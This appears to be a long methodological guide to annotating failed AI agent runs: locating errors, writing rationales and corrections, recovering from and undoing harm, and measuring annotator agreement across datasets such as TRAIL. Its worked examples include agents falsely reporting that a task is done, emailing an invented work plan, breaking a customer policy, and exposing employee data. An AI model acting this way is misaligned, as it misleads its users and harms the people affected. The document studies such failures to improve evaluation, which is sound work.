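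People who help write a guideline know what it was supposed to mean, so their annotations are a poor test of whether outsiders can follow it. A company that plans to hire annotators should try its guideline on a few of them before committing to a large batch. It also needs annotators who know the work. For the airline run, an experienced support agent would probably spot the broken rule faster than an AI researcher, but might need help with the tool logs.

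Li and colleagues give one annotator all the runs of a task, which come from 15 combinations of model and agent software. She has to learn the task only once, and she can compare how different agents handled it. But if she misunderstands the task, the same mistake can affect her annotations of all 15 runs. Having a second person annotate one or two runs of each task would catch some of these mistakes.

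Wang, Feng and colleagues provide one of the clearer figures on expert time. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on a total of 2,790 web-research runs, or over 45 minutes of expert time per run. Two experts checked each run, so each spent about 23 minutes on it on average. At that rate, 500 runs would take at least 375 hours of expert time.

These experts started from drafts written by language models, but their time per run is not far from the times reported for *AgentRx* and TRAIL. The runs and the forms differ too much for a fair comparison, so the figures can't show how much time a draft saves. But they suggest that a draft doesn't make annotation quick when the experts still read the whole run.

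### Starting from a model's draft

Zhao and colleagues used model-written drafts because their dataset contains more than 63,000 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a structured annotation with supporting evidence for each run. Two people then independently reviewed the complete run, verified the evidence and finalized every label. Wang, Feng and colleagues used two models from different developers to propose as many plausible errors as possible, each with a rationale and references to the evidence. Two experts from the pool of seven then inspected the full run and could accept, reject or edit proposals and add errors that both models had missed.

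The second design is less likely to miss errors, because one model may flag an error that the other misses, but it also gives the experts more false alarms to reject. Their screen highlights the proposed errors in red and shows the correct answer to the research question. Both features save time, but they also influence where the experts look. An expert will probably check a red passage more closely than an unmarked one, and so is more likely to miss an error that neither model flagged.

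Another risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen. In Zhang and colleagues' project, both first-pass annotators could see a model's proposed root cause, and the team did not measure how much this influenced them. If both annotators accept the same wrong proposal, they agree without having found the error independently.

Indirect evidence suggests that the annotators did not simply copy the proposals on their screens. Zhang and colleagues later compared their automatic debugger's output with the final human labels. On the largest group of runs, the debugger chose exactly the same step as the human label in only 25% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. If the proposals shown to the annotators were of similar quality, the annotators overruled most of them. This comparison provides little evidence about the cases in which a proposal was plausible but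 wrong.

The crowd workers studied by McDonnell and colleagues also resisted bad suggestions. Reviewers who saw another worker's judgement corrected 82% of the errors and introduced none. But the suggestions came from people, concerned single web pages and included a short excerpt that the reviewer could check immediately. The reviewers also had to explain why they agreed or disagreed. The result may not hold for a fluent diagnosis of a 50-step run, which is harder to check. The study still supports asking reviewers to give a reason whether they accept or reject a draft.

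A team can measure the effect on its own data by hiding the draft for a random tenth of the runs and comparing the labels with those from similar runs where annotators saw it. It can also plant some drafts that name a wrong step and count how many annotators accept. A simpler precaution is to have annotators choose the step before they see the draft, although they then lose much of its help in finding the step.

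When a person reviews annotations drafted by a model, rationales need more care than labels. A reviewer who moves the label from step 4 to step 3 has clearly made her own decision. If she leaves the model's rationale almost unchanged, it is still model-written text that a person has approved. Such text can be accurate and useful, but it is not evidence of how people explain errors. Datasets should store the draft with the final version and record who wrote each field, so that later users can distinguish human-written rationales from approved model text.

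Even when a model finds the right step, its explanation needs a separate check. Wang, Xie and Huo tested how well several models diagnose failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the exact step most often, in 55.9% of runs, but its explanation matched the human one in only 45.9%, as judged by another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the step less often (52.0%), but its explanation matched more often (52.9%). Newer models may well do better on both counts, but drafts of this quality would still give a reviewer a wrong or incomplete reason in about half the runs.

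### Letting a model build its own categories

Models could also create the error categories. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 144 failed desktop runs. The model started with an empty list. After diagnosing each run, it could reuse, add, split or merge categories, or refine their definitions, and it used the updated list for the next run. The team repeated the process with the runs in four random orders.

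No two orders produced a matching subtype name. The lists were also structured differently. One was organized around headings such as "action", "policy", "evaluator" and "visual", and another around a different set of codes. The only order that covered all 144 runs ended with 40 subtypes, and the number was still rising. The team's own list has 30 subtypes, 8 of which never occur in the data.

The lists had more in common than their names suggest. When a model mapped the subtypes onto the human list by meaning, each order recovered between 15% and 28% of the human subtypes, and all four together recovered about 40%. The model found the root-cause step about as often with its own categories (25.6% of runs) as with the human ones (29.2%). These figures come from slightly different sets of runs, so the small gap means little. The model identified the subtype much less often with its own categories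 (4.8%) than with the human ones (36.8%), but this comparison favors the human list because the reference labels use it, while the model's categories first had to be translated.

The experiment gives a practical reason not to let categories grow run by run. If two batches of runs end up with different lists, nobody can combine their counts or tell whether a kind of error has become rarer. However, the evidence for instability is weaker than the zero suggests. Three of the four orders stopped after 47 to 55 runs, so they covered different and much smaller samples. Zhang and colleagues argue that a shortage of data cannot explain the divergence, because the complete order was still adding subtypes at the end, but without a second complete order for comparison, this doesn't settle the matter. Matching by name also counts synonyms as differences.

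The experiment also didn't include people. Four human teams that started from an empty list might also have chosen different names and produced lists that only partly overlapped. So the result doesn't show that only people can build a stable set of categories, and it has no bearing on whether people need to write the rationales.

Other ways of using a model may be more stable. Wang, Feng and colleagues shuffled 4,631 short error reasons that models had written, split them into 58 batches, had a model propose ten types for each batch and merged the results in three rounds. People then combined duplicates, separated types that only looked alike and wrote definitions with inclusion and exclusion criteria. Because the batches did not build on one another, an early run could not shape the whole list as it could in Zhang and colleagues' test. A team with a few hundred rationales could do the same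 on a smaller scale, as long as it finalizes the list of types before it starts counting.

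## Writing the corrective action

After explaining why a step is wrong, the annotator has to state what the agent should have done. A failed run contains the wrong action and its consequences but often no better alternative, so she has to supply one herself.

### How much a correction adds

Suppose the agent could have taken 20 actions at a step, only one was right, and a reader considers each equally likely to be the right one. Information theory measures what the reader learns in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. An annotation that cuts the candidates from N to n gives the reader log₂(N/n) bits.

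If an agent has 20 possible actions, each equally likely to be the right one, an error label rules out only the action the agent took. The label gives log₂(20/19), or about 0.07 bits of information. A correction that names the right action gives log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, nearly 60 times as much. With 1,000 possible actions, the label would give about 0.001 bits and the correction about 10.

The gap narrows when the agent already has a good second choice. Suppose the airline agent gave a 50% probability to promising the change, 40% to offering to cancel and rebook, and 10% to everything else. Labeling the promise as an error provides one bit of information and raises the probability of the second option to 80%. Naming that option as the right action then adds only 0.3 bits. Corrections are most informative when the agent gave the right action a very low probability.

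The calculation also assumes that the correction is right. A wrong correction steers the reader away from the right action just as firmly.

### When several actions are acceptable

Many steps allow more than one good action. Suppose 5 of the 20 actions are acceptable, and the reader knows that there are five but not which ones. She then has to identify the right set of five from 15,504 possible sets.

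| What the annotator records | One right action: candidates left | Bits | Five acceptable actions: possible sets left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 15,504 | 0 |
| The agent's action was wrong | 19 | 0.07 | 11,628 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus one good action | 1 | 4.3 | 3,060 | 2.3 |
| Every acceptable action | 1 | 4.3 | 1 | 13.9 |

An annotator who names one correction doesn't identify which four of the remaining 18 actions are also acceptable. An agent that picks at random among the five acceptable actions is always right, but scoring it against the recorded correction would count it as right only one time in five.

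A step can have more than one correct action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *OPENCUA* that an agent that had to reopen a closed browser tab used a keyboard shortcut in some runs and the history menu in others. Both are valid, but the menu takes many more steps and gives the agent more chances to fail. The team's test on recorded human tasks lists several correct actions for each step.

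Agents can also reach the same result through different interfaces, so a correction that requires a particular menu would mark a valid command as an error. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) judged desktop agents that could use either the screen or the command line. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 had an official score of 45.1%, but it reached 85.0% when the judge read command output and tool responses as well as screenshots. The second figure counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so the extra evidence explains only part of the rise.

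An annotator can record either a list of acceptable actions or a condition that any acceptable action must meet. A list works when the agent chooses from a few buttons or tools. A condition is better for messages and plans, because nobody can list every good wording. In the airline run, the condition could be "The reply refuses the change, offers to cancel for a full refund and rebook at the current price, and leaves the booking alone until the customer agrees." A looser condition, such as "follow the policy", would also be met by a reply that only refuses the change. Annotators can check a condition by writing down one action that should meet it and one plausible action that should not.

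A condition should also refer to the source of a fact, not to the agent's version of it. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, a document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. This run would satisfy the condition "order as many trophies as the agent counted" but not "order one trophy for each category in the document".

The team had the same problem with its automatic checks, many of which only compared values from the same run with each other. It tied the checks to values from a correct reference run, then deliberately altered values to see how many changes the checks caught. With the reference values and a comparison of final results, the checks caught at least half of the changes in 327 of 417 candidate tasks, compared with only three tasks without these two safeguards.

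### The hindsight problem

Annotators usually have privileged information, meaning facts the agent did not have, such as the reference solution or how the run ended. This information helps them find the error, but it can lead them to prescribe an action that the agent had no reason to take.

Hu and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked for his usual order from a salad restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, built on that mistake in later steps, and falsely reported at step 43 that it was done. The right correction at step 3 is to open the order history. An annotator with access to the restaurant's records could name the dish instead, but the agent had not seen the history and could only have guessed which dish to order.

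A corrective action should be one the agent could have justified from what it had seen by then, including its instructions and every earlier observation. The airline correction meets this standard because the fare is in the tool result of step 2 and the rules are in the policy.

Suppose the tool result had left out the fare and the annotator knew it only from the reference solution. The promise would still be an error, since the agent had no grounds for it, but "refuse the change" would fail the test. A customer with a flexible ticket would look the same to the agent at that point, and refusing her would be wrong. The agent should look up the fare or, if no tool shows it, ask the customer.

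A correction must be based on information available before the error, even if the evidence that something went wrong comes later. In the run where an agent built a website in the wrong folder, the proof came at step 23, when git found no repository. At step 2, the agent had only seen that its command printed nothing. "Print the current folder" is therefore a fair correction for step 2, but "move to the right folder" is not, because it relies on information from step 23.

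Screenshots can also reveal the correct action. When Wang, Wang and colleagues turned screen recordings into training examples, they noticed that a frame from the moment of a click may show the mouse pointer already on the correct button, so they used the last distinct frame before the pointer started to move. Annotators should likewise judge a correction from the screen as it was before the action.

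Teams can still use privileged information to produce a correction, as long as they keep it out of what the agent later sees. Hu and colleagues had a model continue failed runs with increasingly detailed hints. The first hint identified the wrong step, the second added the observation that contradicted it, and the third added the affected data. The model had up to eight attempts at each hint level, and a stronger model had one attempt if all of these failed. The team kept the first continuation that completed the task, left the hints out of the training example, and removed any hint information that appeared in the continuation.

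*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew its advice from other attempts at the same task. Its training examples contain the instruction, history, current screen and action, but not the advice. In both projects, models wrote the corrections. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) looks at whether a model with privileged information can learn from critiques of its own runs.

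The simplest safeguard for human annotators is to require that every fact in the correction have a source at or before the labeled step. For a sample of corrections, a second person could read the run only up to that step and judge whether the proposed action makes sense.

### Replacing, recovering and undoing

The right corrective action depends on how far the run has gone. A replacement is the action the agent should have taken instead of the error. A recovery gets the task back on track after the error has happened. Undoing means repairing the harm to people or systems, even if the task is over. The airline case needs a different corrective action at each of these points.

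| Moment | Type of correction | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, before the promise | Replacement | Refuse the change. Offer to cancel for a full refund and book Saturday at the current price. |
| After the promise, before the change | Recovery | Do not call the change tool. Tell the customer that the promise was a mistake, and make the same offer. |
| After the change, within 24 hours of purchase | Recovery and undoing | Tell her that the change broke the policy. If she agrees, cancel the booking for a full refund and book Saturday again at the current price. |
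| Two days later, when she has already paid for a hotel on the new dates | Undoing | Make no further changes. Explain the mistake and pass the case, with a full account, to a colleague who can decide whether to let the change stand or cover her costs. |

The agent would break the same rule again if it undid the change in the obvious way, by moving her back to Friday, because that would be another change to a basic economy ticket. An annotator who writes only the replacement doesn't have to consider this problem.

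#### Recovering after a delay

A replacement action is of little use to an agent that has already made the mistake, and agents often continue for many steps before anything looks wrong. Hu and colleagues studied 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks, with people checking the labels. They disregarded mistakes that the agent later undid. The first clear sign of the error came a median of 17 steps after the error. In 60% of the runs where such a sign appeared, it came only at the last step.

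The team then let each agent take over its own failed runs at various points after the error, without any warning. A task counted as completed if one of three attempts succeeded. Even the best agent completed no more than 25.5% of the tasks from any of these points.

Agents that recognized a problem in the earlier work completed the task only slightly more often than those that did not (15.6% of runs compared with 12.2%). The two groups may have faced tasks of different difficulty, so the true effect of noticing could be larger or smaller. Many agents saw that something was wrong but left the damaged data as it was or repaired only part of it.

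A recovery correction should therefore state what is wrong, what the error has affected and how to repair each part; "notice the mistake" is not enough. One agent had to create five events in a shared calendar but put them in the computer's local calendar, where nobody else could see them. The replacement is to open the shared calendar, while the recovery is to create the five events there, invite the participants and delete the five local entries.

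It is less clear how quickly recovery becomes harder. In Bu and colleagues' tests, every agent did worse after five further steps than immediately after the error, with one falling from 55.1% to 33.5%. Hu and colleagues found no steady decline over 25 steps, but their later starting points include only runs in which the error was still hidden, so each starting point covers a different set of failures.

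#### Learning from people's own slips

People also make mistakes when they demonstrate a task, and their next few actions show how they recover. Earlier projects asked for demonstrations without errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement when they collected 22,625 desktop tasks, because they thought it left agents unable to notice and correct their own mistakes.

A language model compared the screens before and after each action and flagged wrong or redundant steps, giving a reason for each. The agent was not trained to imitate the flagged steps, but they stayed in its history so that the reasoning at a later step could refer to the mistake and correct it. The recovery actions in this dataset come from people, but a model wrote the explanations.

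Human slips cover only some of the mistakes agents make. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 of these demonstrations and estimated that 84.3% of the errors were slips of execution, such as a click on the wrong menu. The share was 19.1% in their own agents' failures, where faulty planning and perception were far more common. The comparison favors their own dataset, but the difference is plausible because a person demonstrating a task knows what she is trying to do.

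A team could combine the two approaches by restoring the state an agent's error left behind and recording how a person recovers from it. The recordings would then cover mistakes that agents actually make.

Some evidence suggests that agents learn things from recoveries that they don't learn from flawless runs. Hu and colleagues trained one model on recoveries and another copy on a similar amount of successful runs from the same tasks. When the trained models took over the original model's failures, the one trained on recoveries recognized the earlier error in 35.2% of cases and the other in 23.6%, up from 19.9% before training. But the model trained on recoveries still completed only 1.9% of these tasks. Models wrote the recoveries, so the result doesn't show how well human-written ones would work.

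#### Undoing harm

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) defines harm recovery as moving from a harmful state to a safe one in the way people prefer. In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting channel. To recover, it deletes the message, checks who can still open the file, shares it in the right channel and tells those affected. A corrective action that only replaced the mistaken step, such as "post it in the accounting channel", would leave the data exposed.

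To learn what people value in such plans, the team first had 20 people compare pairs and explain their choices. From the explanations it derived eight criteria:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with the harm
- how well it focuses on the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how fast it is
- whether it prevents a repeat
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it informs people
- whether it respects the user's choices

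Annotators then compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough. Informing people and respecting their choices mattered more in sensitive settings such as mental health support.

Two annotators judged 130 of the pairs independently, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values. Models had written both the scenarios and the plans, so many plans may have been about equally good, which could also explain the low agreement. The agreement score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

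The judgements still had something in common. The team trained a small model on them and used it to choose among ten candidate plans. The team estimated that people would prefer the resulting runs to those of the unaided agent 67% of the time.

One annotator's plan for undoing harm is a weak standard for judging other annotators' plans. But she can reliably record which data and people the error affected, what the agent can still reverse, and who needs to know. The organization should state in its guideline whether speed or thoroughness comes first, so that annotators don't each have to decide.

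### Choosing a format for each correction

Replacements suit precise formats because the annotator knows the exact state in which the agent acted. She can write an executable call or edit the agent's output. An edit changes something the agent has already done, so it works only as a replacement. Once the customer has read the promise, editing the message no longer helps, and the agent has to send a new one.

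An executable call needs particular care when the wrong action looks right. One agent in Hu and colleagues' data had to write a post on a social network. It typed suitable text, but the text box was not active, so the words went into the browser's search bar. The correction needs to click into the text box before typing, because the typing command alone would repeat the mistake.

Different agents also write the same action in different ways. Hu and colleagues store every action in a shared executable form and convert it for whichever agent takes over. A dataset with executable corrections should do the same, or the corrections will be hard to use with the next agent.

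When the agent has to recover from an error or undo an action, a written instruction with a condition that the final state must meet is usually better, because the state may have changed by the time the agent acts and the right sequence of actions depends on what it finds. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues use plans in ordinary language partly because annotating every low-level action would be too difficult.

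Zhang and colleagues handle side effects well in their prompt for rerunning an agent. They give the agent the replacement, but first tell it to check whether the failed attempt left any side effects and, if so, to take the smallest recovery step. Only a rerun can show whether the agent then succeeds.

### Irreversible actions and cases with no good action

Some errors cannot be undone. In another of Hu and colleagues' runs, GPT 5.5 had to summarize a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document. At its third action, it drafted an email with an invented work plan, invented collaborators and a deadline of June 26, and it later sent that email.

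The corrective action is to open the document before drafting the email. Until the email went out, the agent could have recovered by reading the document and rewriting the draft. After that, it could only send a correction and ask the colleague to disregard the first message. Annotators should therefore note both the root cause and the last step at which the agent could have prevented the damage. That step is a good place for a check or a request for confirmation.

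An irreversible action doesn't always prevent recovery. The agent that ordered nine trophies instead of ten could not take back the order, but it could order one more. The annotator should check whether the agent can still reach the goal before she writes that nothing can be done. In the chat example, anyone who opened the spreadsheet before the agent deleted the message has already seen the data. The correction can limit further exposure, but the annotator should state plainly that the earlier exposure can't be undone.

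When no action could complete the task, as with the deliberately impossible desktop tasks, the right correction is to stop and report that the task is impossible. The annotator should record the evidence for this, such as a missing feature or file. Otherwise, an agent that learns from the correction may start to give up on tasks that are merely hard. Hu and colleagues instruct some of their agents to declare failure only if the task is impossible, for example because the required data does not exist.

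The same applies when the customer's request conflicts with the policy. If she insists on a free change to a basic economy ticket, no reply can both satisfy her and follow the policy. The corrective action is to tell her that the change can't be made for free and name the options she does have, even though she may leave dissatisfied.

Sometimes an annotator can't find a good action because they are looking at too late a step. One of Hu and colleagues' agents tried to type a command, but nothing reached the terminal, which still showed an empty prompt. The agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row until it had used up its allowed steps. No action at the last step could have finished the task. The correction belongs at the first wait, when the empty prompt was already on the screen and the agent could have clicked into the terminal and entered the command again.

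## Checking labels, rationales and corrections for agreement and consistency

A mistaken rationale or correction in a dataset looks much like a good one. To estimate how many are mistaken, teams usually have two people annotate the same runs separately and compare their records. Agreement on labels can be calculated with a simple formula. Rationales and corrections are harder to compare, because two people can describe the same cause in different words or propose different actions that would both work.

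### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators, A and B, judge the same 100 steps.

| | B: error | B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: fine | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 steps, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. Each of them marks 20% of the steps as errors. If they did this at random, the probability that both would mark a given step as an error would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that neither would is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would therefore agree on 68% of the steps on average.

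Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the chance agreement, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance makes the biggest difference when errors are rare. Suppose A and B agree on only 2 errors and 88 fine steps, and each still marks 5 steps as errors that the other doesn't. Raw agreement is again 90%, but chance agreement rises to 87% and kappa falls to 0.23. They agree on only 2 of the 12 steps that at least one of them marked. A long agent run may contain only one or two errors, so a high percentage over all its steps is weak evidence of agreement.

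When annotators choose a step number, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between steps 3 and 4 the same as one between steps 3 and 40. Weighted kappa sensibly penalizes larger distances more, often by squaring them, but it can hide small disagreements. Suppose the labeled steps vary across runs with a standard deviation of 12. Two annotators who always choose steps exactly three apart, in either direction, would get a weighted kappa of about 0.97 even though they never chose the same step. Teams that use the labels to restart agents should therefore also report how often the annotators chose exactly the same step.

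### What the published figures cover

Three of the datasets described earlier come with figures on human agreement, but the figures measure different things.

| Dataset | Reported figure | What the team compared | What annotators could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAErrorBench, Zhang and colleagues | Same root-cause step in 85.8% of runs, same broad category in 94.6%, same subtype in 85.8% | Two annotations of each of 204 runs, before discussion | A model's proposal |
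| *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels | Two annotations of each of 1,184 failed runs | A model's draft |
| TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues | Reviewers changed 5.63% of spans in bug-fixing runs and 5.31% in web-research runs | 63 runs before and after review | The first annotation |

Zhang and colleagues report percentage agreement, which doesn't correct for chance, but the final labels allow a rough correction. More than half of the failures fall into one broad category, so two people who assigned categories at random in these proportions would agree about 35% of the time. That gives a kappa of about 0.92 for the category. For the subtypes, chance agreement is only about 8%, and kappa is about 0.85. Annotators therefore agreed less on the subtype than on the category, but the gap is smaller in kappa than in the raw percentages.

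The percentages also don't show how often two annotators agreed on the whole diagnosis. They disagreed on the step in 29 of 204 runs and on the subtype in 29, so they agreed on both in between 72% of runs, if the disagreements never overlapped, and 86%, if they occurred in the same runs. A team that publishes agreement for each field should also report the share of runs in which all the fields match.

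Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for root causes. If this figure refers to the nine types of cause in their scheme, it corresponds to raw agreement of about 86%. The two annotators would have named different causes in roughly one failed run in seven, even though both had started from the same draft. The team also reports a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for three points in time: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. As in the example above, a value this high is possible even with many small differences between annotators.

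The figures for TRAIL are revision rates. A reviewer who leaves an annotation unchanged may agree with it or may not have looked closely enough to object. The percentages also cover all spans, most of which contain no error. Across both types of run, reviewers changed 62 of 1,141 spans. If errors were as common in these spans as in the whole dataset, about 330 of them would contain errors, so there was roughly one change for every five spans with errors. Deshpande and colleagues describe their figures as high agreement, but showing that would require a second, independent annotation.

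The revisions are still useful because they show where annotators had trouble. In the bug-fixing runs, a third of the revisions concerned "resource abuse", the category for needlessly repeated tool calls. In the web-research runs, the largest share (23%) concerned unsupported statements by the agent. For both categories, annotators have to judge how many calls are too many or how much support a statement needs. A team that sees such a pattern should add examples to its guideline before it annotates more runs.

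None of the three teams reports a separate agreement figure for the explanations. Zhang and colleagues give none for the evidence or the correction either. In their record of the run with the wrong chart type, they note that both annotators chose the same step, subtype and confidence level. But the record contains only one evidence text, so a reader can't tell whether both annotators had the same reason.

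The number of runs with two annotations limits how precise these figures can be. If two people agree on the step in 43 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 93%. If they agree in 175 of 204 runs, as in CUAErrorBench, it is about 80% to 90%. Fifty runs are enough to discover that a guideline doesn't work, but too few to show that a revised guideline works slightly better.

### Comparing two rationales

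Suppose A and B both label step 3 of the airline run as a policy violation and write the following rationales.

- **A:** The ticket was basic economy. The policy rules out changes to that fare. The agent read the fare but took the 24-hour rule for cancellations to cover changes. It promised the change.
- **B:** The ticket was basic economy. The policy rules out changes to that fare. The agent overlooked the fare in the tool result. It promised the change.

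Their labels agree perfectly, but B is wrong about the cause, because the agent's reasoning in step 3 mentions the fare.

One way to detect the difference is to split each rationale into single claims and match them. If A makes a claims, B makes b claims and m of them match, their overlap is 2m / (a + b). Here each makes four claims and three match, so the overlap is 0.75. That seems high, although the two disagree on the cause, which matters most for the repair. Whoever matches the claims should label each one as the requirement, the observation, the cause or the consequence, and report the overlap for causes separately. They should also distinguish a missing claim from a contradiction, because the two rationales would be compatible if B had left out the cause.

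A quicker and more direct method is to show both rationales to a third person and ask whether they name the same cause. Her answer depends on how strict she is, since two vague rationales, such as "the agent misunderstood the policy" and "the agent got the rules wrong", are easy to call the same. To measure her strictness, a team can mix in pairs of rationales from different runs with the same label, after removing names and step numbers. If she finds the same cause in 80% of the pairs from the same run and 30% of the pairs from different runs, the formula for kappa gives (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.71. This isn't a true kappa, because some pairs from different runs will share a cause, but it shows how much of the apparent agreement comes from her leniency.

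The team can also hide the label and ask a reader to recover it from the rationale alone. If she can't, the rationale is probably too vague or doesn't fit the label. If she can, that is weaker evidence that the rationale is good, because rationales A and B both lead her to "policy violation", and so would a circular rationale that only repeats those words. The team should therefore remove the category's name from the version she reads.

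Automatic measures of text similarity are easy to run, but they can give badly misleading scores for explanations. "The agent read the fare and misapplied the rule" shares seven of its nine words with "The agent misread the fare and applied the rule", which gives a different cause for the error, but only three with "It knew the ticket was basic economy but used the cancellation rule", which gives the same cause. The common measures BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and word sequences. BERTScore compares representations of words computed by a language model, so it handles synonyms better, but a high score doesn't establish that two texts make the same claim. Deshpande and colleagues note that the weaknesses of these measures led many researchers to use language models as judges, which have biases of their own and perform poorly on long inputs.

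| Method | Result for A and B | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match single claims | Three of four match | The remaining claim may be the one that matters |
| Ask a person whether the causes match | They don't | Both annotators may name the same wrong cause |
| Recover the label from the text | Succeeds for both | Different causes behind one label; false or circular text |
| Compare the wording | Very similar | Negations and swapped terms |
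| Have readers rate clarity | Both are clear | Whether the text is true |

When a run has two annotations, the best choice for most teams is to have a person compare the causes they give, and match individual claims only if the causes differ. Label recovery is worth adding as a test of new annotators, because it needs only one rationale per run.

### Comparing two corrections

Corrections need a different test, since several actions may be acceptable at the same step. If annotator A writes "offer to cancel and rebook" and annotator B writes "explain the rule and ask whether she would like to cancel and rebook", the corrections differ only in wording. If B instead writes "hand the customer to a human colleague", the two corrections propose different actions.

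A team can ask each annotator whether she would accept the other's correction, rather than whether the two corrections match. She should see the run only up to the labeled step, so that she judges the action on the information the agent had. If the annotators have written conditions for acceptable actions, the team can also check B's action against A's condition. Handing the customer over would fail a condition that requires an offer to cancel and rebook. The annotators then have to decide whether B's action is poor or A's condition is too narrow.

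As with model-written drafts, the team should plant a few corrections that clearly break the policy. An annotator who accepts one, such as "change the flight and apologize for the delay", isn't checking the policy. A correction that both annotators accept may still fail, and running the agent again can reveal that.

### What an audit of TRAIL found

Rationales also let researchers check a dataset without a second annotator, by comparing each explanation with the run and with other explanations. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) checked parts of TRAIL this way in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* and reported three problems. They work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and they examined the annotations while scoring their own system on the dataset, so they had a reason to look for faults in labels that counted against their system. However, TRAIL is public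 and they identify the runs they discuss, so others can check the examples.

The first problem is that the same error can be marked in different places. In one web-research run in TRAIL, an agent repeatedly called a tool that scrolls down a page. The tool takes no arguments, but the agent's model kept sending malformed ones, and the calls failed. TRAIL has separate spans for the model's output and the tool's execution. At steps 4 and 5, the annotator marked only the tool span as the error. At steps 6 and 7, the annotator marked only the model span. The severity rating also changed, from medium at steps 4 and 5 to low at step 6.

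The explanations show that these entries describe one recurring mistake. A reader with only the labels would see formatting errors in two kinds of span and might look for a fault in the tool. The inconsistency also affects tests of evaluators that use these labels. An evaluator that consistently marks the model span, where the bad arguments originate, would miss the labeled location half the time.

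The second problem is overlap between categories. TRAIL defines "goal deviation" as straying from the task or subtask, and "instruction non-compliance" as doing something other than the task provided. In another run, the agent had planned to use its search assistant but answered without it. The annotator gave the same span both labels, rating one high severity and the other medium. Madvil and colleagues argue that both entries describe one failure, which would be counted twice in any table of frequencies. They are mostly right, since in both explanations the annotator faulted the agent for skipping the search. But in one, the annotator also wrote that the agent made up its output, which could be a separate error that neither category describes well.

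The third problem is more serious, because the explanation contradicts the run. An annotator marked a web search as "resource abuse" and wrote that the agent had called the search tool repeatedly with an empty string. In the record, the agent searched twice, both times with proper search terms. The first query was too specific and failed, and the tool recommended a less specific one. The agent sensibly simplified its query, and the second search, which the annotator had marked as an error, returned nine results.

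The annotator may have confused two tools, since the explanation also states that the tool expects no parameters, which is true of the scrolling tool but makes no sense for a web search. The annotator could have seen a real mistake elsewhere and attached the description to the wrong call. Either way, the label on the search is wrong, and because the explanation makes a specific claim about an empty string, anyone can discover this by looking at the query.

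This example also shows the weakness of checking rationales by recovering labels from their text. A reader who saw only the annotator's explanation would easily have guessed "resource abuse", so the rationale would have passed.

Madvil and colleagues call these problems systematic, but they present only one example of each. The examples prove that such mistakes exist in TRAIL despite four rounds of verification. Because the paper gives no error rate, the mistakes could affect 1% of the entries or 20%.

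### Auditing a new dataset

To estimate an error rate, a team has to draw records at random. If an auditor checks 100 random records and finds contradictions in 8, the true rate probably lies between 4% and 15%. For each record, she can make the following checks:

1. **Evidence against run.** Does each quotation occur at the stated step, and does the run support the claims that paraphrase it, including words such as "repeatedly" or "never"?
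2. **Rationale against label.** Does the text describe an error of this category at this step? A rationale about a misread screen doesn't fit the label "policy violation" unless it also names the rule.
3. **Rationale against correction.** Would the correction have prevented the mistake that the rationale describes? "Look up the fare" doesn't fit A's rationale, because the agent had already read the fare.
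4. **Record against similar records.** Do rationales that describe the same mistake come with the same category, kind of step and severity? This check would have caught the scrolling errors in TRAIL.
5. **Errors against overall rating.** If annotators also score the whole run, do runs with good scores contain serious errors?

The last check flags annotations that may be wrong and need review. Madvil and colleagues found 44 runs that scored at least 3.5 out of 5 overall but in which annotators had also marked errors. One run had full marks although the agent had left out a required formatting tag. Both the score and the marked error are reasonable, because the missing tag did no harm. Full marks alongside a high-severity error would need an explanation.

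For the fourth check, the auditor should group the records by cause rather than by label, since annotators have already treated records with the same label alike. A language model can suggest groups of similar rationales, and the auditor then decides which rationales describe the same mistake.

These checks can't detect a false explanation that fits the record, and two annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree with each other. Hu and colleagues had a stronger reference for their desktop tasks. They located the root cause of a failure by comparing the failed run with values from correct runs, and people then verified the result. Few teams have such a reference for whole tasks, but many could prepare a handful of runs with known errors and mix them in with the others. For example, a team that gives a booking agent a deliberately altered policy will already know the cause of the resulting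 mistakes.

### Settling disagreements

In the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, annotators settled disagreements by discussion. This works well when one person has overlooked something, but the more senior or confident annotator may win the argument without being right. Written rationales reduce that risk if both annotators finish them before they talk. A third person can then read the two explanations, look up the cited passages and decide based on the evidence. In the airline run, that person would need only the agent's reasoning in step 3 to reject B's claim that the agent overlooked the fare.

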